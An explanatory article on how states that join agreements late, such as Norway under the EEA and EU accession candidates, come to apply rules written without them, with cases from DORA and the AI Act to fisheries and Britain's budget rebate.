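# Latecomers bound by rules written without them: the EU, the European Economic Area and international AI agreements

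## What does it mean to join rules written by others?

States that join an international agreement after others have written it, or come under its rules in some other way, can seldom change the text. In some arrangements, they also keep applying new rules without a vote on any of them. One example is the European Economic Area (EEA), the agreement that extends the single market of the European Union (EU) to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU and have no vote on its laws.

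The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage IT risks and handle incidents, is a typical case. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, adopted it on 14 December 2022. Norway had no vote in either body. On 20 February 2025 the EEA Joint Committee (2025), in which the EU sits with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, took DORA into the EEA Agreement with 24 adaptations. These mostly concern institutions, wording and dates. For example, Liechtenstein's Ministry of Finance stands in for a central bank, and a later starting date replaces 17 January 2025. None of them changes what a bank has to do. Norwegian legislators could accept or refuse DORA, but they could not edit it. Norway can depart from an EU regulation only where the regulation itself or the EEA Agreement leaves room, according to *Forordning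 om digital operasjonell motstandsdyktighet i finanssektoren (DORA)*, an explanatory page from Finanstilsynet, the country's financial regulator. The government sent a bill to parliament on 7 March 2025, and the Norwegian act took effect on 1 July, as Finanstilsynet later noted.

The Norwegian parliament counted 245 EU acts that the Joint Committee added to the EEA Agreement between 1 January and 18 May 2026 (Stortinget, 2026). The committee added 55 more at a single meeting on 5 June, most of them on food and animal feed, according to *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). These totals give an idea of how routine the process is, but they are a poor measure of lost influence because a limit on some substance in cattle feed counts as much as DORA.

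### The basic terms

A founder is a state that took part in writing an agreement's original rules. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, uses the term "negotiating State" for nearly the same idea. A latecomer, or later entrant, is a state that joins an agreement, or comes under its rules, after the founders have written them.

A country is a rule-maker if it has a vote on the rules it applies, and a rule-taker if it must apply them without one. Either kind of country can be a founder or a latecomer. Poland joined the EU in 2004, almost half a century after the founding treaties, and votes on new EU laws like any other member. Norway helped to negotiate the EEA Agreement and so counts as one of its founders, but it is a rule-taker for the EU laws that reach it through that agreement.

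The founding bargain is the exchange of obligations and benefits that led the founders to agree, and which they do not want to reopen. In the EEA, the core of the exchange is that Norwegian companies compete in the EU's market on the same terms as companies from member states, and in return Norway keeps adopting the laws that govern that market. Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this continuous updating a "prerequisite" for taking part.

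Accession is the legal act by which a state joins an existing treaty or organisation. The United Nations Environment Programme defines it as accepting an offer to become party to a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. It has the same legal effect as ratification, by which a state that has signed a treaty confirms that it accepts the obligations. A state that accedes is therefore a full party, even though it joined late. The founders, however, control who can join. A treaty may be open to every state or only to a limited number, and if its text does not address accession, a state can accede only if the negotiating states agreed to allow it or do so later.

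### Applicant, associated state, outsider

Three kinds of state follow rules that others wrote, and people often confuse them in public debate. They can look identical to a company that has to comply, but they differ in what happens when the rules change and in the source of the duty to comply.

A country that joins the EU accepts the existing rules and gets a vote on future ones. According to the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*, a country negotiating for membership has to adopt established EU law and show that it can apply and enforce it. This body of law, called the acquis, consists of all the EU treaties, laws and court rulings that a new member must accept. The word "negotiations" can mislead because, as EUR-Lex's *Accession negotiations* explains, the talks concern the conditions of entry and focus on how the candidate will adopt and implement the acquis. A candidate may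 win extra time through transitional arrangements. Once it has signed the accession treaty, it can comment on draft EU laws and speak in EU bodies, and it gets a vote on the day it becomes a member. Until then it has to adopt rules it can't vote on, possibly for a long time, since every EU government must agree before the talks can close.

An associated state accepts existing and future rules with no prospect of a vote on them. Norway is in this position with DORA. A country can also choose to remain an associated state rather than become an applicant and then a member, as Icelandic voters did in 2026 when they rejected further talks on full EU membership. Iceland still had to keep up with EU laws. Within weeks, a Commission official warned Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein to do more to meet their obligations under the EEA Agreement, as reported in Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur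 de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

An outsider has not accepted the rules and no treaty obliges it to apply them, but its companies must comply if they want to sell in the market concerned, or to obtain technology from suppliers who are under those rules. Norway itself has been in this position with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk. The European Parliament approved the act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* set out a plan to have a matching national law in force from late summer 2026. By August 2026, however, the AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement and the minister responsible was hoping to present a bill in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for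 KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The EU's duty to label AI-generated content, which began to apply that month, therefore had no force inside Norway, but Norwegian firms whose AI systems were for use in the EU still had to follow the EU rules.

A country can be an associated state for one law and an outsider for another, and it can move from outsider to associated state once the formal steps are complete. The law may change before then. The EU amended its AI Act, with effect from 27 July 2026, before Norway had incorporated the original version. On 30 October the Norwegian government opened a consultation on the changes. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) points out that Norway had no vote in adopting them.

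### Consent, and the cost of refusing it

Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on the law of treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without its consent. The convention makes it harder to impose an obligation than to grant a right. Under Article 35, an obligation arises for a third state only if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, a right also needs the third state's assent, but the law presumes that assent unless there are signs otherwise. The one exception, in Article 38, is that a treaty rule can bind a state that never joined if the rule becomes customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory.

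Norway's duty to apply DORA fits this scheme. Norway consented to the EEA Agreement, and again when it agreed to add DORA to that agreement. It also has a formal power, the right of reservation, to refuse new EU laws.

The pressure to join comes from what a state or company would lose by staying out. A Norwegian software company can ignore the AI Act only by giving up its customers in the EU. A government that declines a law on the single market puts its companies' equal footing there at risk. The law of treaties barely addresses this kind of pressure. The convention includes fraud, the corruption of a state's representative, and the threat or use of force among the possible grounds for setting aside a state's consent, but not exclusion from a profitable market. A latecomer's signature can therefore be valid even if no government would willingly have chosen the alternative. The principle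 of consent protects a state from being bound in its absence, but does not reduce what it loses by refusing.

### A scale of voice

"Having a say" covers very different amounts of power, and a government that advertises its influence may mean no more than that it receives the drafts. Six steps are worth keeping apart:

1. Being informed: the state learns of a draft before it becomes a rule.
2. Being consulted: the rule-makers ask for its opinion and are free to ignore the answer.
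3. Sitting in the room: its people attend and speak in the meetings that work on the text.
4. Voting: its vote counts towards the result, although others can outvote it.
5. Being able to block: a rule cannot pass, or cannot apply to that state, without its agreement.
6. Being able to propose: it can put a draft on the table, and so settle what the others vote on.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are called the EEA EFTA states because they belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the EEA. Most of what they can do in the making of EU law falls within the first three steps. This is usually called decision-shaping, which means helping to prepare a rule through experts, comments and lobbying, without a vote on it. EFTA (2025) lists seats in the Commission's expert groups and committees, "without the right to vote", along with written comments, work in EU agencies, and national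 experts on loan. The Commission must seek advice from experts in these countries in the same way as it does from experts in member states. But EFTA's *Decision shaping* explains that the Commission invites them for their professional qualifications and does not regard them as representatives of their states.

The value of this participation is open to dispute. The Government of Liechtenstein's *Monitoring of draft EU legal acts* calls the right of consultation an effective instrument for representing the country's interests, while acknowledging that Liechtenstein has no right of co-decision. EFTA concedes that its members have little influence once a draft leaves the Commission, and gives this as the reason to be active early. Neither source is disinterested, so EFTA's concession is more telling than Liechtenstein's positive assessment. The article *Third State participation in EU agencies*,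 in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes non-members' seats in EU agencies, which carry no vote, as part of an exchange in which non-members help shape decisions if they accept mechanisms that make the agencies' decisions binding on them.

A state need not climb the steps in order. EU member states vote, but only the Commission has the right to propose new EU legislation, so even voting members do not reach the top step. Norway has no vote but can block in a limited sense. It can use its right of reservation to keep a law out of the EEA Agreement, but it cannot stop the EU from adopting that law for itself. A country that has signed its accession treaty but not yet entered the EU attends meetings without a vote, much as Norway does, but is due to gain one when it joins.

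### Changing the rules: amendment and adjustment

How much a state gains from having a say also depends on how the agreement can be changed. An amendment changes a treaty's text and normally binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes a set figure or list under a simpler procedure and can bind all parties.

Suppose that ten states sign a treaty requiring them to report every data centre above a certain size. An eleventh state joins later and wants to add inspections, which would require an amendment. Under the default rules in Article 40 of the United Nations convention, every state that has consented to the treaty may take part in deciding on the proposal and in negotiating it, so the latecomer has the same right to participate as the founders. But the amendment binds only the states that accept it. If six founders agree to inspections and four refuse, the four remain bound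 only by the original text, and the treaty then exists in two versions. Unless it declares otherwise, a twelfth state that joins after the amendment takes effect will be bound by the new text in its dealings with the states that accepted it and by the old text in its dealings with the four that refused.

Now suppose that the eleventh state only wants to lower the size at which reporting begins. If the treaty lets its parties adjust that number by, say, a two-thirds vote, the new figure applies to all of them, including any that voted against it. This is consistent with the rule of consent, because the default in Article 40 applies only where a treaty does not provide otherwise, and each party accepted the voting procedure when it joined. In doing so, it gave up the chance to refuse each later number. A latecomer's vote can therefore help bind an unwilling founder, which an amendment under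 the default rules can never do, but only on matters that the founders chose to leave adjustable.

The EEA decision on DORA has features of both. The Joint Committee changed only an annex to the agreement, as in an adjustment, but the change still needed Norway's consent.

Founders have reason to want stability because each made concessions in return for the others'. A clause that looks minor to a newcomer may be the reason a reluctant founder signed. If one newcomer can reopen it, the next can too, and so can any founder that regrets its own concessions. But latecomers could not object while the text was being negotiated, and their circumstances may be unlike anything the founders had in mind, so they have reason to want a say. Where the rules keep changing, joining also commits them to apply laws not yet drafted when they joined, or to keep bearing the consequences of refusing them. The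 challenge is to give latecomers real power over revisions without reopening the founding bargain.

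## Why do founders refuse to renegotiate with newcomers, and why do newcomers still join?

Founders often refuse a newcomer's request for a small change, even when its membership is worth much more to them than they would lose by agreeing, because other applicants may then demand the same. Suppose the founders would lose 1 unit of benefit by exempting one applicant and gain 3 from its membership. They would benefit from agreeing if no one else asked. But suppose five more applicants, who would have joined on the ordinary terms, now hold out for the same exemption. By exempting all six, the founders would lose 6 units to gain the 3 from the first applicant's membership. An exemption based on something only the first applicant has, such as an unusual climate, is less risky because fewer states can ask for the same.

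A concession to a newcomer can also upset the founders' deals with each other. If a newcomer gets generous farming rules cut back, a founder that accepted strict industrial rules in return for them will want to reopen those too. Agriculture was among Charles de Gaulle's main worries when, as president of France, he rejected British entry to the EU's forerunner in 1963. Schneider's *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* describes how Britain wanted to protect its own farmers and give Commonwealth countries access to the common market, while France wanted to shield European farmers from outside producers. All the other members criticised the French position, but the talks collapsed and Britain had to wait another ten years. De Gaulle also feared that British entry would strengthen American influence and weaken France's position in Europe, so it is hard to say how much farm policy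 alone mattered.

### More members, more vetoes

Newcomers also bring votes, and sometimes vetoes. The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. In the United States, for example, a new law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing policy, so adding a veto player can reduce the number of proposals able to pass but never increase it. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, adds that large changes also become less likely as the players' views move further apart.

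Tsebelis gives the EU as an example. Until 1987 governments in the Council normally waited for unanimity, so each of them was a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, which required well over half the votes. Hundreds of laws followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. But the same treaty also committed them to finishing it by the end of 1992, so the new voting rule probably wasn't the only cause.

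A new veto makes a difference only if the newcomer's views lie outside the range of the existing members' views. If two members with vetoes want rules of strictness 6 and 10, a third that wants 8 will block nothing that both of them would accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A newcomer that wants 2 could block changes that the first two would accept. Founders therefore have little to fear from the vetoes of states with similar views, however many join.

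The danger to founders depends on the agreement's voting rule. If every change needs unanimity, newcomers cannot undo the founding bargain, because each founder can block them. But newcomers can still stop the founders from updating it, or hold up other business until they get something in return. Under majority voting, a single newcomer can block very little, but a large group of newcomers can help rewrite the original rules. Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad in general, because that depends on whether one likes the existing policy. Founders usually like it, at least at first.

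### Why start with a small group?

Founders can limit these problems by choosing which states to admit and when. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, asked why many international organisations start small and expand, when they could start with nearly all the states their designers hope to include. One explanation, they argue, is that an organisation can reach deeper cooperation, with members accepting more demanding rules, if it starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits the others later.

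The main assumptions are that some states want more cooperation than others, that the organisation can admit them in order, keenest first, and that all members follow one common rule. If all the states negotiate at the outset, the reluctant ones help set the level of cooperation, and it ends up low. If the keen states go first, they can set a high level, and each reluctant state later has to choose between accepting it and staying out.

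The case for admitting states in sequence depends heavily on the assumption that all members follow one common rule. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, cites studies that found little support for the idea that a larger membership means shallower cooperation. This fits Michael Gilligan's 2004 argument that there should be no such trade-off where members may set their policies at different levels. A reluctant state can then join at a low level without lowering the others' commitments, so the founders have less reason to keep it waiting. Tariffs can differ between members in this way, but a single market relies much more on common rules, so the case for sequence is stronger there.

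### Ten states and one rule

A small example combines these arguments. Ten states differ over how strict a rule should be. State 1 wants strictness 1, state 2 wants 2, and so on up to state 10. A state's loss is the distance between the rule it follows and the rule it wants. With no agreement, each state sets its own rule and loses nothing.

States 6 to 10 then form an agreement and set strictness at 8, the middle of their range. Four of these five lose 1 or 2 by compromising, so the example assumes that they gain enough from a common rule to make up for the loss. Once the agreement exists, any state outside it loses 8, perhaps because its companies can no longer sell to the founders.

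| State | Loss with no agreement | Loss outside the agreement | Loss inside, with the rule at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

All five latecomers join because each loses less inside the agreement than outside it, though all would have been better off if nobody had founded it.

Now the ten members vote on changing the rule. Under a simple majority, six votes are enough. States 1 to 7 want less than 8, so the rule comes down until it settles between 5 and 6, where no six states agree on which way to move it. That is roughly where it would have ended up if all ten had negotiated from the start under the same voting rule, so the founders have gained nothing lasting by starting with a small group.

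If a change needs eight votes, the rule stays at 8, because only seven states want a less strict one. It would also stay at 8 if a change needed separate majorities of founders and latecomers, since only two of the five founders want less. If seven votes are enough, the rule falls to somewhere between 6 and 7, depending on who writes the proposal. State 7 casts the deciding vote and prefers anything between 6 and 8 to the existing rule. Tsebelis calls a player that can make take-it-or-leave-it proposals an agenda setter, and here that power can change the result by up to a full point of strictness. The founders could not easily reverse the change, because raising the rule again would take seven votes and at most four states would want to.

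The example assumes that states know what they want and never learn from experience. Suppose experience shows that strictness 8 is a mistake. If state 8 accepts the evidence, eight states will vote for a lower figure and the rule can change. But if states 8, 9 and 10 doubt the evidence or profit from the current rule, the threshold that protects the founding bargain from latecomers also lets these three preserve the founders' mistake, even though the other seven think the rule is wrong.

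### Joining gladly and losing anyway

States 1 to 5 are in the position that the political scientist Lloyd Gruber described in *Ruling the World* (2000). The book is about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the European Monetary System, which limited swings between its members' exchange rates. According to Cafruny's (2001) review, Gruber thinks the leading theories of international relations tend to assume, wrongly, that cooperation benefits everyone who signs up.

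Gruber (2001), in *Globalization and Political Conflict*, argues that some states would gain from a new arrangement even if they were its only members, so they can "go it alone". Once they do, the old situation is no longer available to anyone. The remaining states can join an arrangement they dislike or stay out, which would leave them even worse off. They join without anyone having to threaten them, though they would have preferred to keep the old situation.

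Gruber (1999), in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, argues that Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred to keep floating exchange rates, and joined the European Monetary System only because France and Germany could set it up without them. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that Mexico and Canada joined NAFTA without being bullied or coerced, even though their governments intensely disliked it. If Gruber is right, the fact that many countries joined an agreement willingly is poor evidence that it is good for all of them.

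Gruber's account is hard to test because nobody can observe how Mexico would have fared if NAFTA had never existed. In a 2002 Ipsos-Reid poll that Lusztig and James cite, Mexicans were the most likely of the three publics to see themselves as NAFTA's losers, and Americans were the most likely to see themselves as winners. The poll fits Gruber's account, but Mexican public opinion in 2002 is weak evidence of what the government expected when it signed.

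Schneider gives a more positive account of the EU, in which each enlargement increased the total gains of membership for both old and new members. The evidence includes growth of about 3.8% a year between 1997 and 2005 in the countries of the eastern enlargement. Most of those countries joined only in 2004, so the prospect of membership would have to explain much of that growth. Schneider and Gruber also make different comparisons. A country can gain a great deal by joining the EU rather than staying outside it, and still be worse off than it would have been in a Europe without an EU. Gruber's argument concerns the second comparison, which growth figures after accession cannot settle. But it would be a strange comparison to insist on for eastern Europe, where few people would regard a Europe without the EU as the better alternative.

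Losses may also turn into gains with time. Gruber considers the objection that if open markets eventually make every country richer, the states that left the others no choice did them a favour. He replies that openness brings lasting growth only under certain political arrangements, which the inequality it creates may weaken. This leaves open whether the losers eventually gain. A latecomer might also come to agree with the rule itself, as state 3 would in the example if it came to prefer strictness 7 after some years.

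Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join international institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why these institutions have grown in number and strength. Gruber's mechanism could well explain some agreements even if it doesn't explain the general trend. It also works only where the founders don't need the latecomer. An agreement to cut a pollutant achieves little if the largest polluter stays out, so that state can hold out for better terms.

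Even powerful founders may leave some terms open. Gruber (2005) points out in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* that most of the newer arrangements leave considerable room for later changes. The European Monetary System, for instance, let its members realign their exchange rates periodically. Gruber asks whether the prospect of a change of government is part of the reason. Gruber (1999) argues similarly in *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance* that the governments behind NAFTA wanted joint institutions that would make the agreement less burdensome for their successors, who would then be less inclined to undermine it. Founders who want a deal to last therefore have a selfish reason to let dissatisfied members improve their terms.

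### Who pays for a new member?

The ten-state example also leaves out side payments, the compensation some states give others for accepting a result. Moving the rule from 8 to 5.5 would reduce the latecomers' combined loss by 12.5, from 25 to 12.5, and increase the founders' by 6.5, from 6 to 12.5. If these losses could be converted into money, the latecomers could pay the founders to accept the looser rule and still be better off.

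In Schneider's theory of EU enlargement, compensation is instead meant to win over existing members that expect to lose from a newcomer's arrival. Every member must approve an enlargement, so a member that expects to lose can delay the talks until it gets a better offer, even if the EU as a whole would gain. Either the newcomer temporarily gives up some benefits of membership, or the members that want enlargement pay.

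Spain's entry in 1986 involved both. Spain had 17,000 fishing boats, more than all the existing members combined, and France and Ireland feared for their own fleets under the common fisheries policy, whose first rules dated from 1970. The two countries asked for limits on Spanish catches for at least ten years. French and Irish patrol boats fired on Spanish trawlers, and Spanish fishermen burned foreign lorries. Spain rejected a transitional arrangement in 1984 but later agreed to wait seven to ten years for full integration into the policy.

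Greece, which had joined only in 1981, worried that two more poor members would take some of its EU funding. It withheld its approval until the others offered a deal that largely protected its share. Germany, which expected to gain from the enlargement, agreed to pay more into the common budget. Within a few years of joining, Greece was using its veto to defend its own terms against the next arrivals, much as a founder would.

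*Enlargement Processes and Distributional Conflicts* (Schneider 2007) also tests the theory statistically, using all five enlargement rounds up to 2004. It finds that the EU restricts newcomers' rights when members are in conflict over who gains and who loses. The candidate's bargaining power and the availability of other compensation also affect the result. *Discriminatory EU Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains* (Pluemper and Schneider 2007) finds that the members most likely to suffer from enlargement are those that profit from EU funds and those close to applicants with much higher unemployment. Germany and Austria fit the second description. Before the eastern enlargement, workers in both countries feared competition from cheap labour, and the German government insisted on limits. The exact strength of these effects is uncertain because there were only five rounds and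 the member states were largely the same from one to the next.

According to Schneider, however, candidates have to accept temporary limits only when some member expects to lose. This counts against the idea that existing members simply take whatever they can from a weak applicant. The findings also help explain how founders can refuse to renegotiate and still make deals, since the bargaining is largely over money and time and leaves the common rules in place.

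Fishing rights, farm payments and access to jobs are benefits of membership. By 2026 the EU was also considering limits on newcomers' power over decisions. In June the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, accepted that new members might have no veto at first, according to European Pravda's *Кос підтвердила, що ЄС може позбавити нових членів права вето* (2026). In November Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026) reported that the EU was moving towards a 10-year probation period for all new members. Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026) reported that the candidates would have no say on the safeguards. The headline refers to Viktor Orbán, who repeatedly used Hungary's veto to hold up EU decisions while he was prime minister.

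Existing members cannot easily take vetoes away from one another, because each would have to agree. An applicant is easier to restrict because it needs their approval to join. But a limit on one newcomer also sets a precedent for the next, and Montenegro's president warned of this kind of danger in December (Euronews, *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says*, 2026). In Schneider's theory, temporary limits do newcomers no permanent harm because they expire. Schimmelfennig, in *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU's enlargement dilemma*, proposes letting committed candidates join quickly but giving them full rights only as their institutions improve. If the existing members judge that improvement, a newcomer can't be sure that its restrictions will ever end.

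## How much of the EU's rulebook can an applicant change?

Before joining, an applicant can change very little of the EU's rulebook beyond dates, money and a few narrow exceptions. Several countries got much more after joining, when the other members needed their consent.

### What the talks are about

Besides treaties, laws and court rulings, the acquis includes resolutions, foreign-policy instruments and agreements between member states on EU business, according to the European Commission's *From EU Membership Application to Accession Negotiations*. It also keeps growing, and North Macedonia must apply it "as it stands at the time of accession", according to the negotiating framework in the European Union's *General EU Position*. North Macedonia therefore has to accept laws that the members adopt during the talks. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) noted that Ukraine accepted the acquis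 on courts, rights, public procurement and related subjects as in force on 3 June. Ukraine asked for no exceptions in these fields and agreed to consider later changes, according to Sud.ua's *EU Sets Key Conditions for Ukraine*.

The Commission divides the acquis into 33 chapters, such as fisheries or taxation, and groups them into six clusters. Officials first screen each chapter to find where the candidate's laws differ from the EU's. The member states then set benchmarks, which are conditions for opening a cluster or closing a chapter, and decide unanimously whether the candidate has met them. A single government therefore has dozens of chances to delay a candidate. Chapters are closed only provisionally, and the members can reopen one if the candidate stops meeting the conditions or the EU has since passed new laws.

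None of this lets an applicant negotiate the content of the rules. The framework for North Macedonia allows transition periods, limited in time and scope, but these "must not involve amendments to the rules or policies of the Union". The EU can also adapt a law to a newcomer's circumstances, but only by applying principles the law already contains.

Even the negotiating frameworks vary little between candidates. European Pravda's *Kyiv will take the Albanian path to EU membership* (2024) found that the Commission had mostly copied Ukraine's draft from the one for Albania and North Macedonia. *EU Adopts Negotiating 'Frameworks' for Ukraine and Moldova* (Emerson and Blockmans, 2024) describes the two countries' final texts as practically identical. A clause dating back at least to Turkey's framework (European Union, 2005) requires a candidate to accept the results of any other accession talks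 as they stand when it joins. It may therefore be bound by terms that another candidate negotiated.

Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, had little room to bargain. *Negotiating for EU Membership* (Nikolova, 2006) describes how the EU also set them conditions that were not in the treaties. Before it could open talks, Bulgaria had to agree a timetable for shutting four units of its Kozloduy nuclear power station. The prime minister called this a "diktat". The government had to accept the closures, but it bargained over compensation and settled after the Commission offered substantial aid for the energy sector.

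### The fishing rule of 1970

Existing members can also add to the acquis when they expect new members to join. The six founders of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, agreed on the principles of a common fisheries policy on 30 June 1970, the day entry talks opened with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway. They made it law on 20 October. Its central rule gave every member state's fishing boats equal access to the other members' waters, with a five-year exception for some coastal strips up to three miles wide.

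The Commission had proposed such a policy in 1968, so the founders did not invent it for the accession talks. But the applicants had much richer fishing grounds, and Norway alone caught more fish than the six founders combined. The applicants would have been very unlikely to vote for equal access in that form, so the founders had a strong reason to settle the matter before the applicants had a vote.

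The applicants objected. Equal access stayed in the law, but they obtained a temporary exception to it. Until the end of 1982, any member state could reserve the waters within six nautical miles of its coast for boats that traditionally fished there from local ports. The limit was twelve miles along certain stretches, including parts of the British and Irish coasts and most of Norway's. Parts of Normandy and Brittany also had the twelve-mile limit, so France, a founding member, benefited too.

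Britain, Ireland and Denmark accepted these terms in December 1971. Norway held out for a permanent guarantee but got a protocol acknowledging how much fishing mattered to it. Its fisheries minister, Knut Hoem, resigned over the deal in January 1972. In a referendum that September, 53.5% of Norwegian voters rejected membership, including about seven in ten in the three northernmost counties.

Fishing alone cannot explain that result. The margin was nearly 147,000 votes, several times the number of Norwegian fishermen. Farmers also campaigned against membership, as did many people who objected to giving up any sovereignty. The fisheries deal gave opponents a concrete example, a rule about Norwegian waters that six other countries had agreed among themselves on the first day of the talks.

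The other three applicants joined in 1973, so they had votes when the exception was about to expire. By then coastal states had extended their fishing zones to 200 miles, which gave the members far more to argue over. The dispute lasted for years, and Denmark held out longest. In January 1983 the members renewed the exception for ten years and let every state apply it out to twelve miles along its whole coast. They also divided the catch of the main stocks into fixed national shares, based largely on what each country had caught in the past. They have renewed the exception every time since, most recently until the end of 2032. Equal access remains a principle, but a boat can use it to fish those stocks only if its country has a share of the catch.

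### What Icelanders heard in 2026

In 2026 the Government of Iceland announced a referendum on resuming the EU accession negotiations of 2010 to 2013 (*Government proposes referendum on whether to return to EU accession talks*, 2026). On 29 August, 52.8% voted against and 47.2% in favour, on a turnout of 82.5% (Strong, *Iceland's EU vote was really about fish*, 2026). Only the capital, Reykjavik, had a majority in favour (Ha and Melley, *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*, 2026).

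The fishing industry led the opposition. A Gallup poll that Strong cites found that 90% of companies connected with fishing opposed membership, and the historian Valur Ingimundarson called the loss of full control over fisheries the "fundamental objection". Marine products made up nearly 40% of the value of Iceland's goods exports in 2024, according to the Financial Times' *Brussels set to lure Iceland into EU with fishing policy exceptions*. Before the campaign, ODIHR (2026), the office that observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, also expected the currency and international security to feature prominently. The gap was under six points, so it is hard to be sure that fishing decided the vote. Opponents could also point out that Iceland was already in the single market through the EEA, so it had less to lose by refusing talks than most applicants would.

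The two sides told voters different things about what Iceland could obtain. The government said it would ask for "full authority" over the country's fishing system, according to the food news agency efanews. SeafoodSource's *Icelanders vote no on exploring EU membership, aligning with fishing interests* reports that the foreign minister said Iceland would refuse to let the EU decide its catch limits and quotas. Costas Kadis, the EU's fisheries commissioner, encouraged these hopes by telling the Financial Times that there was "definitely room for flexibility" and that exemptions would be part of the discussions. Days before the vote he was more careful. Bonini (2026), in *Enlargement, Kadis opens to Iceland*, reported him saying that an accession treaty could contain certain derogations, meaning exemptions from EU rules, but that it was too early to comment on what Iceland might get. Opponents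 replied that equal access was a non-negotiable part of the acquis. A partisan article, The Conservative's *Icelandic Foreign Minister Spreads Misinformation*, accused the foreign minister of misleading the public by suggesting that exemptions might be permanent.

Some exemptions from EU law are permanent, so opponents were wrong if they meant that none can be. Sweden has been exempt from the EU's ban on snus, a moist oral tobacco, since it joined in 1995, on condition that it keeps the product out of other member states. Malta, which joined in 2004, may permanently restrict purchases of second homes. But no entrant has obtained exclusive control of its whole fishing zone. The nearest precedent is a 25-mile zone around Malta, where EU law mostly limits fishing to boats under twelve metres. The limit applies to every nationality, though in practice it suits a country with a fleet of small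 boats. The Icelandic government proposed to ask for much more than this.

How secure any concession was would have depended largely on where the negotiators wrote it down. An exemption in an accession treaty is fairly safe because changing it takes the consent of every member, including the country that benefits. The national catch shares are in ordinary EU law, which a qualified majority can change. They would probably have favoured Iceland at first, since few foreign boats have fished its waters since the 1970s, but opponents were right to warn that a majority might later change them.

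Neither side could point to an actual offer because, according to the trade magazine Fish Focus, Iceland and the EU had never formally negotiated the fisheries chapter in the earlier talks. Möller (2026), in *EU–Iceland Relations After the Referendum*, argues that a deal acceptable to Icelanders would have required the EU to concede too much, while candidates that had waited much longer watched for what they might ask for in turn. Möller's view seems more likely to be right, given how little earlier applicants got, but a rich country of 400,000 people that the EU wanted for strategic reasons might have done better than most.

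### Britain and the budget

On 21 April 1970, two months before the entry talks opened, the founders also decided that the Community's budget would come from customs duties, levies on imported food and a share of value-added tax (VAT), up to 1% of a common tax base. Most of the money went to farmers. Britain imported much of its food from outside the Community and had a small farm sector, so it stood to pay in a lot and get little back.

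British negotiators foresaw this. They negotiated a phase-in of Britain's payments and an assurance that the Community's institutions would have to find a fair solution if an "unacceptable situation" arose, but the founding members did not change the financing decision.

In 1974, a year after Britain joined, a new Labour government demanded better terms and threatened to leave without them. The other members agreed in March 1975 to refund part of a country's contribution if it paid too much relative to its wealth. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, presented this as a success, and in a referendum that June two thirds of voters chose to stay. But the conditions for a refund were so tight that Britain never received one.

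Margaret Thatcher took up the complaint in 1979 and won temporary refunds the next year. In May 1982 Britain tried to force a lasting settlement by blocking the annual rise in farm prices. By custom a government could veto a decision if it claimed a very important national interest was at stake. But the treaty required only a qualified majority for farm prices, and this time the other governments outvoted Britain.

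Two years later Britain had a better opportunity. Farm spending had nearly exhausted the Community's revenue, and every government had to agree to raise the VAT limit from 1% to 1.4%, and every member state had to ratify the change. At Fontainebleau in June 1984, Thatcher accepted the increase in return for a permanent rebate, which refunded 66% of the gap between Britain's share of VAT-based payments and its share of spending within the member states. If Britain supplied 20% of those payments and received 10% of 30 billion in spending, the gap would be 10% of 30 billion, or 3 billion, and the rebate would be about 2 billion.

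Britain kept the rebate, with some changes, until it left the EU in 2020. The other members paid for it, with a reduced share for Germany, which was already the largest contributor. The founding bargain stayed largely intact, including the types of revenue chosen in 1970 and the farm policy that had caused the imbalance. Britain obtained this large and lasting correction only after eleven years of membership, when the founders needed its signature.

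### Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995

The three countries that joined in 1995 worried instead that single-market rules would require them to admit products they had banned, because some of their limits on harmful substances were stricter than the EU's. Their governments had to win referendums on membership and could not easily defend admitting these products. The existing members did not want to rewrite EU law for applicants or give them permanent exemptions across a whole field.

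Under the accession terms, listed EU provisions would not apply to the three new members for four years, while the EU reviewed those provisions under its normal procedures. After that, EU law would apply to them on the same terms as to everyone else. The review was not guaranteed to change anything, but the three countries would be members while it took place, with 11 of the 87 votes in the Council. That was well short of the 26 needed to block a proposal, so they depended on allies such as Denmark, which also favoured strict standards.

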